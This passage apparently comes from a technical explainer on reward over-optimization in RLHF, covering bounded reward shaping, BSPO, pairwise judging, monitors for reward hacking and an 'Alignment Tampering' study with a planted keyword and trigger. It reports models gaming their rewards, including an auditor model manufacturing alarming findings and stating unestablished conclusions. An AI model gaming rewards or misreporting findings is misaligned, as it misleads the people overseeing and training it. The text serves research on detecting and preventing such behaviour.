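The shaped reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and levels off as the policy improves. A bonus of one point adds 0.23 to the shaped reward of an answer that would otherwise tie with the reference, but only 0.03 if the answer is already three points ahead.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. After one pass through the data, the policy trained with the ordinary reward had a length-adjusted win rate of only 0.1 per cent against its starting model, compared with 70.8 per cent for the policy trained with the shaped reward. Clipping scores to a range around their running average did not help, perhaps because the upper limit rose along with the scores. A fixed ceiling did help.

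The shaped reward improved the best checkpoint only slightly. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The point where the reward levelled off was also a useful signal to stop training. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because GRPO has no value function for large rewards to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO's rescaling enlarges the small differences that shaping leaves.

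Bounding the reward also limits how much any bonus can amplify a behaviour under a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the largest possible bonus multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 22,000. That is enough to raise its probability from one in 10,000 to 69 per cent, but from one in a million to only 2 per cent. At the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiment, the bound offers practically no protection at the optimum.

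### Keeping the policy within the reward model's data

Staying close to the starting model, as a KL penalty encourages, doesn't ensure that the policy stays where the reward model is accurate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, propose a constraint based on the reward model's own training answers. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), works as follows:

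1. The developers give the reward model a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the answers from its preference data.
2. During reinforcement learning, this output estimates the probability of each token that the policy writes. A token counts as unsupported if its probability is zero. (In practice, the method needs a small cutoff instead of exactly zero.)
3. The value function normally predicts the reward the policy will earn from that point on. For an unsupported token, BSPO replaces this prediction with the lowest possible value.
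4. The token then gets a poor advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values once the policy has stopped using unsupported ones.

Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with a large reward model as the true reward and smaller ones as proxies. The proxies agreed with the large model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1 per cent when they contained unsupported ones. Under BSPO, the true reward kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse.

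BSPO should work well against gibberish, but it may miss an otter comparison, which consists of ordinary words in a plausible order. Each token can be supported even if the preference data contains no answer with that comparison. BSPO also assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar answers, so it doesn't correct biases that the reward model learned from them.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them separately

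A judge that sees only one answer must rate it in absolute terms. Comparing two answers to the same task may make an empty claim in one easier to notice. Rosu and Wang (2026) compared rewards based on each kind of judging in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted in those models' system prompts.

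They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the target's behaviour looked, and the other was an all-or-nothing reward in tests with planted behaviours. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This pairwise reward held up better, but the auditor also needed to train on targets with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch. That version's audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false positives was 99.6.

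A biased judge is still biased when it compares answers. With the accidental weight for "notably", an answer containing the word would win 71 per cent of comparisons against an equally good answer without it. Comparing all pairs in a group of 16 rollouts also takes 120 judgments instead of 16, although comparing each rollout with a single reference answer avoids the extra judgments.

### Finding a habit while it is still rare

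A developer who suspects a habit can compare the scores of rollouts with and without it, as OpenAI did for goblins. The difference shows whether training is pushing towards the habit. To find out whether the reward model itself favours it, the developer has to add the habit to an answer or remove it, then score the answer again. The two differences in score can have opposite signs, as they did for one of the outside reward models in *Alignment Tampering*.

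The developer can also estimate the pressure before training begins. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula for the optimum under a KL penalty that gives the change in the average of any measured quantity f:

change in f = Cov(f, e^(r/β) / E[e^(r/β)])

The covariance and the expectation use only samples from the starting model. If f is 1 for answers that show a habit and 0 for all others, the formula predicts how much the habit's rate will rise. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, estimates of the reward gain usually settled after fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though they needed more when β was small. But a sample of that size would usually miss a habit that appears once in 10,000 answers.

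During training, developers can count features in the rollouts they already have. Suppose they track 10,000 words, each appearing in one answer in 10,000 at the start. In 100,000 rollouts, each word should appear about ten times. Chance alone would at least double the count for about 35 of the words, but would hardly ever triple one. With a bonus of 1 and the ordinary gradient, a word's rate triples after two-thirds of the time it takes to reach one half. Under the natural gradient, it triples after 12 per cent of the time it takes to reach one half under that gradient, so developers would have time to react in either case. Counting separately for each system prompt would give an even earlier warning of a habit like the goblins. Word counts can't detect sycophancy, which needs a classifier or a human reader.

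Miao and colleagues offer a monitor for reward hacking that doesn't require a list of features. They found that answers GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's internal representation. The monitor measures the share of answers that are statistical outliers at the 1 per cent level. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000 could add at most 0.1 percentage points to that share, so the monitor is better at detecting widespread hacking than rare behaviours.

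### The remedies that failed against alignment tampering

*Alignment Tampering* tested three robust reward models, WARM, RRM and InfoRM, on the policy that used the keyword "AI" mainly in its better answers. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts. The table shows the results under PPO. The keyword's rate started at 19 per cent. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the new answers to the starting model's.

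| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that slowed the keyword's growth also lost much of the improvement in quality. All three reward models amplified the keyword almost equally under best-of-N.

The researchers also tried fresh comparisons over five rounds. The keyword spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then quality was also improving more slowly. After the first round, nearly all the new answers contained the keyword, which left few new pairs that could show whether people liked it.

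Detection was only partly successful. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters in a language model's internal representation. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary policy. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the planted trigger. But the method's false positive rate was 56 per cent, too high for practical use.

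These failures are strong evidence that developers can't rely on a more robust reward model to remove a habit closely tied to quality. They are weaker evidence about ordinary biases, because the researchers engineered that tie, and even a perfect reward model would have made the keyword more common at first. Avoiding the trade-off requires the policy to write good answers without the keyword often enough for training to reinforce them. Developers could encourage this by fine-tuning on such answers before reinforcement learning, since the keyword did not spread in the control experiment that separated it from quality.
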